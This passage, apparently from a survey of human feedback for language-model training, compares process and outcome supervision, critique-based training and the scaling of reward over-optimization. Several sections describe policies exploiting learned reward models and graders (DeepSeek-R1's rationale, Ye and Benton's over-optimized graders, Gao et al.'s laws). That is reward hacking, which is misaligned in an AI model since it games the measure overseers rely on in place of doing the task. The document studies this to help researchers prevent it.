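Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision is enough to get right answers, but that sound reasoning requires process supervision or a reward model that imitates it. Most of their evidence for process supervision comes from training on solutions that people wrote. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the step labels, and they differ by about nine wrong answers out of 1,319 and two faulty solutions out of 200, neither of which is a convincing difference.

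The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps by itself. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

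People also found it harder to judge reasoning when the answer was right. On the training data, two raters agreed about the first wrong step 92 percent of the time, though this figure is somewhat inflated because raters who often disagreed were removed. When the final answer was right, raters agreed 87 percent of the time about whether the reasoning was sound, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that mistakes are subtler when they don't lead to a wrong answer. Kappa is also lower because these solutions rarely contain mistakes.

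### Competition problems and 800,000 labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* with harder problems, a stronger model and about 80 times as many step labels. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and an early version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

To start, labellers had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions, and further test questions during the work identified labellers whose work got worse. They saw each problem's final answer but not a reference solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular method. They labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but ambiguous or added little, and negative otherwise, and they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has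 about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

In each of ten rounds, the researchers sampled many solutions and chose for labelling those that the current process reward model scored highly even though the final answer was wrong. They retrained the reward model between rounds. It must have misjudged at least one step in each chosen solution, whereas solutions with obvious mistakes would have taught it little. Because of this selection, only 13 percent of the solutions labelled in these rounds ended in a right answer, although 74 percent of the labelled steps were correct.

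The process reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. If it gives four steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.90, the solution scores 0.26, mostly because of the third step. Multiplying also slightly penalizes longer solutions. If every step gets 0.98, a 10-step solution scores 0.82 and a 20-step solution scores 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead gave almost the same results.

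GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and the process reward model's top choice was correct for 78.2 percent of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from newly released science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model chose a correct answer for 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for majority voting.

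These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so they differed in more than the kind of label. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the simulated labeller also worked better than automatic answer checks, because the labeller could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong steps. In this simulation, labelling convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

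### Why the two studies disagreed

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the amount of supervision. In their simulated experiments, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Step labels did better when the same number of solutions was labelled each way.

Harder problems probably contributed too. When most attempts fail, another "wrong" label adds little information, but marking the first mistake is still informative because its position varies between solutions. On GSM8K, the outcome reward model had already learned much of what the step labels could provide.

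The two groups disagreed about which kind of reward model is better at choosing among finished solutions. Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues also used their reward models to train the model that writes the solutions. The models they trained were about equally accurate, with 12.7 percent wrong answers using an outcome reward model and 12.9 percent using a process reward model.

### Step labels from machine rollouts

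Both sets of results are now history as measures of what models can do. By 2025, a majority vote over eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model by Qwen, a Chinese developer, answered 87.1 percent of MATH problems correctly. Most newer work also avoids paying people to label steps. The usual substitute is a rollout, in which a model continues a partial solution to the end. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

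value of a step = continuations that reach the known answer / all continuations from that step

This value measures the chance of success from a given point, which can differ from whether the step is correct. Suppose a developer samples eight continuations and labels a step correct if any of them reaches the right answer. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10 percent of the time, at least one continuation has a 57 percent chance of succeeding, which would get the wrong step labeled correct. A correct step can also be labeled wrong if the problem is so hard that only 10 percent of continuations succeed, because all eight will then fail 43 percent of the time.

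Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), at Qwen, measured the damage in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They compared process reward models trained on labels from rollouts, from a language model that judged each step, or from the people who labelled PRM800K. The best-of-8 score is the share of problems answered correctly when the reward model picks one of eight solutions, averaged over seven tests. The error-finding score combines how often the reward model finds the first mistake in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a correct one.

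| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | Error-finding (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, with less than a third as much training data. The difference was largest on the two hardest of the four problem sets, where the rollout-trained model wrongly reported a mistake in 59 percent of the correct solutions in one set and 46 percent in the other. Such errors would be expected if rollouts often fail after correct steps. On grade-school problems, the rollout-trained model did better than the human-trained one. The judge and the rollouts labelled the same solutions, but the human-labelled solutions in PRM800K came from a different model, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole difference.

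The best-of-8 scores rank the three sources in the opposite order, though the differences are small and a majority vote scored higher than all three, at 66.2. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so rejecting a correct answer with faulty steps does not raise a reward model's score. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct answers and found that faulty steps became more common as problems got harder. Developers who test a process reward model only on final answers may therefore choose one that misses faulty steps.

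They therefore kept a solution only when the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60 percent of the data without making error-finding noticeably worse than with the judge alone. By 2025, PRM800K was no longer the best source of step judgments for this kind of maths. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the filtered data scored 73.5 for error-finding, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on PRM800K's human labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that they only prompted to find the mistake, scored 87.9.

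### Why DeepSeek-R1 used final answers

DeepSeek trained its R1 models without any learned reward model for reasoning tasks. For maths problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran tests. Another reward covered the output's format. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), learned reward models are open to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning, whether they judge steps or final answers, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds two reasons from DeepSeek's failed early attempts at process rewards. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

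R1's algorithm sampled 16 solutions to each question and compared each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the format reward is set aside, each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a solution receives the same advantage, so Solution 2 for Julia's boat would get +1.73 even on its false steps. The method relies on false steps leading to wrong answers more often than to right ones, so that training over many samples makes them less likely.

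Training with only these rewards raised R1-Zero's score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American maths competition. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 partly with thousands of more readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. The report shows that a developer can do without human step labels when a program can check answers, but it has no controlled comparison with such labels, so they might still have helped.

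Models can also learn to check steps from outcome rewards alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for correctly judging whether a solution's answer was right began to check individual steps in their written reasoning. According to the paper, this should happen when the validity of the steps determines the outcome, which isn't the case in solution 2.

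### How much outcome labels can teach in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcome labels doesn't take vastly more data than learning from a label on every step, even though an outcome label seems to carry far less information. Their method assigns a reward to every possible step so that the rewards in each solution add up, as nearly as possible, to its outcome. Suppose a task has two steps, and solutions earn 1 if both steps are good, 0.5 if one is bad and 0 if both are bad. The totals show that a bad step lowers the total by 0.5, though nobody labelled any steps.

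With high probability, the error in estimating how well a new policy will do is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled solutions, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. If the new policy reaches some situation and takes a certain step there ten times as often as the old policy did, C is at least 10. The result rests on these assumptions:

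- **Outcomes add up.** The outcome of a solution equals the sum of its true step rewards.
- **The truth is among the candidates.** One of the reward functions under consideration is the true one.
- **The data cover the new policy.** The old policy must have taken, often enough, every step that the new one would take.

The bound also grows with the number of steps, so doubling the steps takes eight times as many solutions to keep the same bound. Jia and colleagues consider this growth acceptable because they wanted to rule out exponential growth, but it would noticeably raise costs for a developer who pays for labels.

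Coverage is the hardest assumption to meet for language models. In the two-step example, a good and a bad first step led to the same choice of second step, which made the comparison possible. A language model's situation normally includes everything it has written so far, so two solutions that differ in step 1 never reach the same situation again. In their analysis of DPO, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering individual steps then amounts to covering whole solutions, which can take exponentially more data.

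The theorem is also about earning the outcome reward. If that reward depends only on the final answer, solution 2 earns the same reward as a flawless solution, and outcome labels cannot distinguish the two, however many are collected.

Jia and colleagues also proved that a developer can use the change in the success rate of rollouts as a step reward without changing which policy is best. A step that raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.7 gets a reward of 0.2, and one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 gets a reward of -0.1. If the reward were instead the success rate after the step, the harmful step would get 0.8 and the helpful step only 0.7, and training on such rewards can produce a worse policy.

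### Long agent tasks

An agent may take dozens of actions, such as clicks, commands and searches, before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut than in maths, so developers have to estimate it from the final outcome.

People also have difficulty finding the step that caused a failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students looked for that step in each of more than 1,000 failed agent runs. When two students examined the same run, they chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time, came within five steps of each other 50.3 percent of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues' raters had agreed 92 percent of the time, but they were judging solutions with about six steps each. A developer who trained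 an agent on one student's labels would often penalize a step that another student considered harmless. After a further review to remove ambiguous runs, the benchmark uses the labels to test automatic methods of finding the cause.

Other projects use less human feedback on individual steps. In *OSReward* (2026), people judged whether whole computer-use runs succeeded, and researchers used these verdicts to test reward models. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes a training system in which people or automatic checks pass or fail a whole run, and language models then supply the step-by-step detail. For *TRCA* (2026), people and GPT-4o labelled individual actions only to diagnose problems, while fixed rules supplied the training rewards. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes nearly all the work it covers on process rewards since PRM800K as an attempt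 to get step-level signals without human step labels.

### When people should still judge the steps

Human step labels make the most sense when no program can check the answer, as with an informal proof or a legal argument. Lightman and colleagues point out that judging such a solution means looking for its first mistake anyway. A rater who rejects a proof because of its third step can record that step's number in a second or two, so labeling the steps takes little more time than giving a verdict. Step labels lose this advantage when a program can check the answer, because the check takes almost no human effort.

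Human labels for each reasoning step can also be worth buying when people will rely on the reasoning as well as the answer. A tutoring program can filter out wrong answers automatically, but a student would still see faulty explanations like the one about Julia's boat. In the 2022 study, about one in five right answers from the most outcome-based model had faulty reasoning. A developer could now use a strong language model to find most of these faults, and would need people mainly to check a sample of its results and settle the cases where they conflict with rollouts. Those people must be able to follow the reasoning. Even for grade-school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues accepted fewer than one in four of the raters they tested.

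## Training on written critiques and corrections

A critique can describe any fault a rater can put into words, including a missing fact that nobody could underline. Most of the training methods described so far need a number, a label or a pair of answers, and a critique is none of these. Take the critique of answer A about the atmosphere: "Argon is third, not carbon dioxide. Give its share, and drop the remark about gravity." Developers have three main ways to train on it:

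- A person or a language model rewrites the answer to follow the critique, and the policy trains on the rewritten answer.
- A reward model learns to write critiques like this one before it gives a score, and the policy trains on the scores.
- Someone condenses many critiques into a rubric, a set of grading instructions such as "take off 20 points for each false fact", and a language model grades new answers with it.

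*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with written feedback, arranges methods by how much of the feedback text they keep. Early versions of the first method discarded the critique after the answer was revised, so the model learned only the parts of the critique reflected in the revised answer. Some later versions keep the critique in the training input, so the model trains on the critique and the revised answer together.

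### Learning from revised summaries

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, introduced a simple version of the first method, which they later named imitation learning from language feedback:

1. A language model summarizes a Reddit post.
2. A person writes down what is wrong with the summary.
3. A language model reads the post, the summary and the critique, and writes several revisions.
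4. A scoring function picks the revision that best follows the critique.
5. The policy trains to produce that revision from the post alone.

Developers can repeat the cycle with critiques of the retrained policy's summaries, though the main experiments ran it once.

The follow-up, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, derives step 5 from a more general aim. An ideal policy would give each summary x a probability proportional to exp(β × R(x)), where R(x) is its quality and β controls how strongly the policy favours the best summaries. Nobody can sample from that policy directly, so the method samples revisions and weights each one by

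ideal probability of the revision / probability of getting it from steps 1 to 3

The denominator is unknown, so Scheurer and colleagues assume it is the same for every revision, on the grounds that good human feedback makes all of them good. If β is then very large, all the weight falls on the top-scoring revision, and the loss becomes −log P(best revision | post).

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers wrote 100 critiques themselves and fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Human judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 51 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries. Both figures have a standard error of 5 points, so the 7-point difference on 100 test posts is weak evidence that the first model was better. The human-written summaries were also a weak baseline, since Reddit users had written them for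 their own posts.

In the 2023 experiment, paid annotators critiqued one summary, compared two others and wrote an ideal summary for each of 5,000 posts. Judges preferred the ideal summary to the Reddit user's own in 72 percent of cases, which made it a harder standard to meet.

| Method | Preferred to the annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the first drafts | 27.3% |
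| GPT-3 trained on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, with the best of 64 outputs picked by a reward model | 50.8% |

The difference in results between training on revisions and training on human summaries is small enough to be due to chance, but even a tie is surprising because the human summaries were better than the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues found that GPT-3 already gave the revisions a higher probability than the human summaries, and suggest that the revisions were easier to imitate.

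The reward model in the last row was trained on the annotators' comparisons. That row comes from a separate evaluation with different competing summaries, so the increase of almost 20 points is approximate. Using this reward model to pick the best of 64 first drafts, without any training on revisions, beat every fine-tuned model in the table that produced a single summary. The comparisons were at least as useful as the critiques here, although using them this way meant generating 64 summaries for every post. Combining the two kinds of feedback also worked well.

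The critiques explain only part of the improvement in the revisions. When the model revised a summary without seeing the critique, judges preferred the result to the first draft 59.4 percent of the time. Showing it the critique raised this to 63.9 percent, and picking the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1 percent. About half of the total gain over 50 percent came from asking for a second attempt. The critique had a clearer effect on the fault it named. Revisions fixed the most important fault the annotator identified 31 percent of the time without the critique, 50 percent with it, and 57 percent when the best of five was picked.

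In 2022, only the largest models could follow such feedback. When asked to delete up to three named words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 percent of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version did so about 8 percent of the time. By 2025, CH-Wang and colleagues could use an 8-billion-parameter Llama for the rewriting.

### Verdicts, comments and corrections for a chatbot

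Few experiments have collected several kinds of human feedback on the same outputs. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) collected several kinds from paid crowdworkers who asked chatbots for help with tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau. The two main chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each had about 3 billion parameters and could search the internet.

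The worker marked each reply as satisfactory or not and, if not, wrote a comment on what was wrong. The worker then identified the source of the fault and corrected it by writing a better search query, selecting a useful search result the chatbot had overlooked, or, for any other fault, writing a better reply. The chatbot continued from the corrected version, so one bad reply didn't spoil the conversation.

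The table shows the share of replies that people marked as good after each kind of training.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Good or bad verdicts | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the part that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| The same corrections plus verdicts | 47.0% | 59.1% |

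Corrections to the part of the system that failed did better than any other single kind of feedback. They largely solve the credit assignment problem, because a corrected search query trains only the part that writes queries. They raised the share of good replies 4.5 points more than training on corrected replies did for SeeKeR, but only 1.7 points more for BlenderBot 2. SeeKeR has a separate step for picking out knowledge from search results, so it could train on the selected results directly.

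Written comments did worse than simple good-or-bad ratings on both chatbots, probably because of how they were used in training rather than because they were detailed. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbots to reproduce the comments, marked with special tokens, in the hope that this would also improve their ordinary replies. A chatbot trained this way learns to predict complaints but never sees the reply that would have prevented them. A shortage of comments can't explain the result, since workers found fault with about 18,700 replies in the first training set and rewrote only 6,600. Nobody tried using the comments to revise the replies, though Xu and colleagues mention the 2022 method of Scheurer and colleagues as a possible improvement.

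The method also affected how much the verdicts helped. The figures in the table come from DIRECTOR, which gives the chatbot a second output that estimates, word by word, whether a reply is going wrong. When the researchers instead used the same verdicts to pick the best of several finished replies, the shares of good replies were 36.1 and 53.7 percent. DIRECTOR can steer a reply while the chatbot is writing it, whereas picking among finished replies works only if one of them is good.

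These workers were paid to answer every question about every reply. Xu and colleagues expect that asking for so much detail would put off ordinary users, and that a public service might do better to ask for only a click or a natural comment.

### Critiques and edits from 7,000 people

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques and corrections for the chip maker NVIDIA on a much larger scale. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each answer, always starting with a verdict such as "The response is mostly helpful". Other annotators then edited some of the answers to follow these critiques. After cleaning, the data included about 81,600 answers with critiques and 14,500 with edits.

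The researchers trained one 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write critiques like those written by humans, and another to edit answers using critiques. When a user asks a question, a third model drafts an answer, the critique model writes up to three usable critiques of it, and the editing model revises the draft.

To test whether the critiques matter, Wang and colleagues trained another editor on the same edits without the critiques. The table gives scores on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. Arena Hard has difficult prompts, many of them technical, and AlpacaEval has easy ones.

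| System | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Draft edited without critiques | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Draft edited with critiques | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning for the editor | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| Drafting model critiques and edits its own answer | 84.6 | 64.6 |

On easy prompts, the editor did better without critiques. An answer to "How did US states get their names?" may need only general polish, which an editor can learn from examples of good edits. On hard prompts, editing without critiques did not improve the answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that hard tasks require targeted feedback. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the Arena Hard scores have a margin of about 1.5 points either way. The drafting model's critiques of its own work were four to five times as long as the trained critic's and often included requests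 for more detail. These critiques made the answers much longer but did not improve the answers to hard prompts.

The largest gains came from generating 8 drafts per prompt and 16 useful critiques per draft, then using a reward model to pick the best answer. This raised the Arena Hard score to 92.7, the highest reported in March 2025. In a small test with human judges, the edited answers were better than a single draft on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9 percent of the time.

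The researchers fine-tuned models on the system's final answers to about 22,000 prompts so that the models could give improved answers without critiques at the time of use. The model that had written the drafts rose from 85.0 to 88.4 on Arena Hard. A weaker Llama model of the same size rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but much of that increase may come from imitating a stronger model. The reward model's choice among eight versions also contributed to both gains, so neither gain shows how much the critiques alone added.

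### Learning to grade from an expert's critiques

A revision trains the policy on one prompt, but a reward model that has learned from a critique can grade any number of new answers. The policy can therefore get more training from the same amount of scarce expert feedback. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how much more, using language models in place of human experts.

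The experiments used two tasks that no program can check. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the second, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. For each story or plan, the expert wrote a long critique and then a score from 0 to 100. A copy of the small model was the everyday grader and supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

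Ye and Benton measured success as the performance gap recovered:

(expert's score after training − score before training) / (best achievable score − score before training)

To find the best achievable score, they trained the policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded samples. This raised story scores by 39 points and plan scores by 18. A method that raises story scores by 13.7 points therefore achieves 35 percent of that 39-point gain.

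In the baseline, the small grader had only the expert's own instructions. The policy soon over-optimized against this grader. Stopping training when the expert's score began to fall recovered 8 percent of the gap for stories and 39 percent for plans.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small grader with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Small grader with a rubric | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
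| Grader fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

### What a rubric could and couldn't do

The expert model wrote the rubrics in this experiment. It read ten graded stories and the small grader's attempts at grading them, then wrote instructions to bring the small grader's judgments closer to its own. Ye and Benton regard this as a stand-in for a human expert writing a rubric. People write instructions of this kind in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a language model generates training data from a list of principles.

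For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics, kept the three whose scores best matched the expert's on 800 test grades, and averaged the scores from those three. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 new stories. If the expert's scores had fallen noticeably, the researchers started again with a new rubric. Almost all the improvement came from the first rubric. Nearly every story tended to score close to full marks on later rubrics, so the policy had little to learn from them.

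For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's plain instructions. Haiku 4.5 already graded plans fairly well, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit guidance. Putting a few of the expert's complete critiques in the prompt as examples also mostly failed, although it recovered about 35 percent of the gap for stories when each prompt had its own examples.

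Only ten critiques went into each rubric. Most of the expert's work went into choosing between rubrics and watching for over-optimization, which needed many grades. Ye and Benton looked for a way to predict whether a grader would be safe to train on. For a small training step, they estimate

change in the expert's score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

Here η is the step size, and the grader's advantage is how far it scores an answer above the average for that prompt. Suppose the expert scores two stories 60 and 40, and the grader's advantages are +1 and −1. The average product of score and advantage is (60 − 40) / 2 = 10, so training should help. If the grader's advantages are reversed, the average is −10 and training should do harm.

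This measure helped to rank similar graders, but during training it usually predicted a rise in the expert's score even while that score was falling, possibly because policies sometimes collapsed suddenly into incoherent or overlong text. A developer therefore can't replace the expert's checks with one good measurement at the start.

### Critiques compared with scores alone

Fine-tuning the grader worked much better than prompting it. The grader learned to reproduce the expert's whole critique and the score that followed. It trained first on 3,000 to 20,000 graded stories, then on new ones as the policy changed. A small amount of this training reduced the grader's agreement with the expert, and agreement improved only with more examples and several passes over them.

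To test whether the written critiques mattered, Ye and Benton trained another grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as the largest critique-trained version. The policy over-optimized against this grader within 200 steps. Updating the grader with fresh scores restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy exploited it again just as fast every time. The grader trained on critiques held up much longer, with updates only every 800 steps, and recovered the whole gap.

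Another test used the expert's critiques without the scores. The small grader read the expert's critique of a story, used it to grade the story, and then trained to give the same grade without it. This worked as well as training on critiques and scores together, recovering about 80 percent of the gap. This could be the paper's most useful result for training with human experts, who may find it easier to explain a fault than to score a story on a 100-point scale.

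The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the expert's critiques. The critique-trained grader also wrote out its reasoning before each score, whereas the scores-only grader gave only a number. Some of the critique-trained grader's robustness could come from that reasoning. Testing a grader that reasoned freely but trained only on the expert's scores would have separated the two effects. Ye and Benton ran this comparison only on stories.

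The result seems to contradict the *HelpSteer2-Preference* study, in which writing a justification first made a reward model less accurate. That study's dataset was fairly small, and Ye and Benton's graders also got worse with few examples. Its justifications also came from many people, whose explanations vary more than one model's. The tests differed too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used RewardBench, which has fixed answers, while Ye and Benton let a policy search for answers that the grader overrates, and a reward model can do well on the first test but fail the second.

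The experiment's biggest limitation is that it used a Claude model as the expert. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when it graded the same story repeatedly, but it was still one grader with one set of tastes, whereas human experts would differ from one another. In the second task, the expert and the grader were both Claude models, which may have made the expert easier to imitate. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and note that runs with identical data differed considerably.

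Human critiques would also be expensive in these quantities. For stories, the fine-tuned version that needed the fewest critiques used roughly 7,500. If an expert took 20 minutes to read a story and write a detailed critique, 7,500 critiques would take 2,500 hours.

### Vague, ignored and wrong critiques

Some critiques contain nothing that a model can act on. Wang and colleagues found that many of their trained critic's comments described an answer without suggesting any improvement, and a typical set of ten contained only about two useful ones. They sorted the comments by counting words such as "however", "lack" and "improve", a crude method that takes little computation. With 16 useful critiques instead of 2, the Arena Hard score rose from 87.0 to 89.0, though the two scores' margins of error overlap. Scheurer and colleagues avoided some vagueness by asking annotators for only the most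 important shortcoming.

Editors sometimes ignored good critiques. Early in HelpSteer3, many made the changes they thought necessary instead, and often just deleted text. An editing model trained on such examples would learn to ignore critiques. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model compare each critique with the editor's own summary of the changes, and dropped critiques that the editor hadn't addressed.

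The researchers' first editing model still returned about 30 percent of answers unchanged, even when the critique identified clear faults. Human editors leave most of an answer as it is, so a model trained to predict each word of their edits scores well by copying. The researchers then trained a reward model to score edits that followed the critique higher than edits that did not and higher than unchanged copies. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model no longer returned answers unchanged.

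A wrong critique can do more damage than a wrong vote. A careless vote between two answers can reward a falsehood already in one of them, but a rater who wrongly tells the model that argon makes up 9 percent of dry air adds a new falsehood to the text it learns to write. The selection step in Scheurer and colleagues' method could make this worse, because it favours the revision that follows the critique most closely, whether or not the critique is right. Tayal and colleagues warn of a similar risk when the critique stays in the training input, since a model may learn to follow every critique, including false ones.

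Agreement between raters offers some protection against rater mistakes. Wang and colleagues noticed that a lone dissenter was usually mistaken, so for each answer they kept only the three raters whose verdicts were closest, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* had done. But this filter also discards the rare rater who spots a fault the others missed. Having a model criticize its own answers is no substitute for human raters because, as Tayal and colleagues point out, a model can't find errors that stem from gaps in its own knowledge.

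### Feedback applied too broadly

A correct critique can still cause problems if the model applies it where it doesn't apply. Someone who writes "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" may want emojis everywhere else. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 pieces of such feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

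Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a small training set. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies and others that only look similar. For feedback about answering Python questions with code alone, a similar-looking prompt would ask about C++ libraries. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing dataset. The model answers all of them, then revises its answers to the relevant prompts to follow the feedback. Training minimizes

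DPO loss on relevant prompts + λ₁ × imitation loss on unrelated prompts + λ₂ × imitation loss on similar-looking prompts

The first term teaches the model to prefer its revised answers to its original ones. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its original answers wherever the feedback doesn't apply.

The table compares C3PO with simpler methods. The first column shows how much better the new answers followed the feedback where it applied, and the second shows how much the targeted behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same.

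| Method | Where the feedback applies (higher is better) | Elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on revised and original answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

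Putting the feedback in the prompt had the strongest effect where the feedback applied, but it also greatly changed answers where it didn't, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply it selectively. DPO without the two extra terms performed worst. Training on revised answers, the method closest to that of Scheurer and colleagues, also changed answers to other prompts. Scheurer and colleagues could not have seen this problem in their experiments, because they trained and tested the model on a single task.

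GPT-4 wrote the relevant and similar-looking prompts and, for most of the feedback, also judged the answers. The scores therefore depend on how GPT-4 interpreted the scope of each piece of feedback, which may differ from what the user intended. For example, a user who asks for no emojis in emails to their boss might also want none in emails to clients, but one sentence of feedback may not specify this.

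## How often to collect feedback during training

A rater's judgment, whether a click or a full critique, describes an output from one version of the model, and training then changes the model. Suppose raters compare short answers to questions like the one about the atmosphere, and the longer answer is usually better because it omits less. A reward model trained on these comparisons will probably learn to score length highly. Training the policy with this reward model then makes its answers longer, until they reach 400 words and are unlike any the raters saw. The reward model still scores them highly, although people would find them padded. The raters' judgments remain correct for the answers they compared but are outdated as a guide to the policy's new answers.

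The starting model also produces few good answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that this makes the reward model unreliable for high-scoring outputs, which training pushes the policy to produce.

### How over-optimization grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect with GPT-3 models and a simulated rater in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They collected no further labels once optimization began. Two formulas describe R, the simulated rater's average score for the policy's outputs:

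reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d)

best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so it measures how far the policy has moved. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain as the policy moves further. With invented values of 0.3 for α and 0.1 for β, reinforcement learning raises the score to a peak of 0.74 at a distance of 7.4. The score then falls back to zero at a distance of 20.

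The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after experiments with up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, then checked it by picking the best of 60,000. Larger reward models had a lower β under reinforcement learning. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the policy's score, but training the reward model on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

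Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how much improvement one fixed set of comparisons can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the improvement over the starting policy is roughly proportional to

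√min(log M, K)

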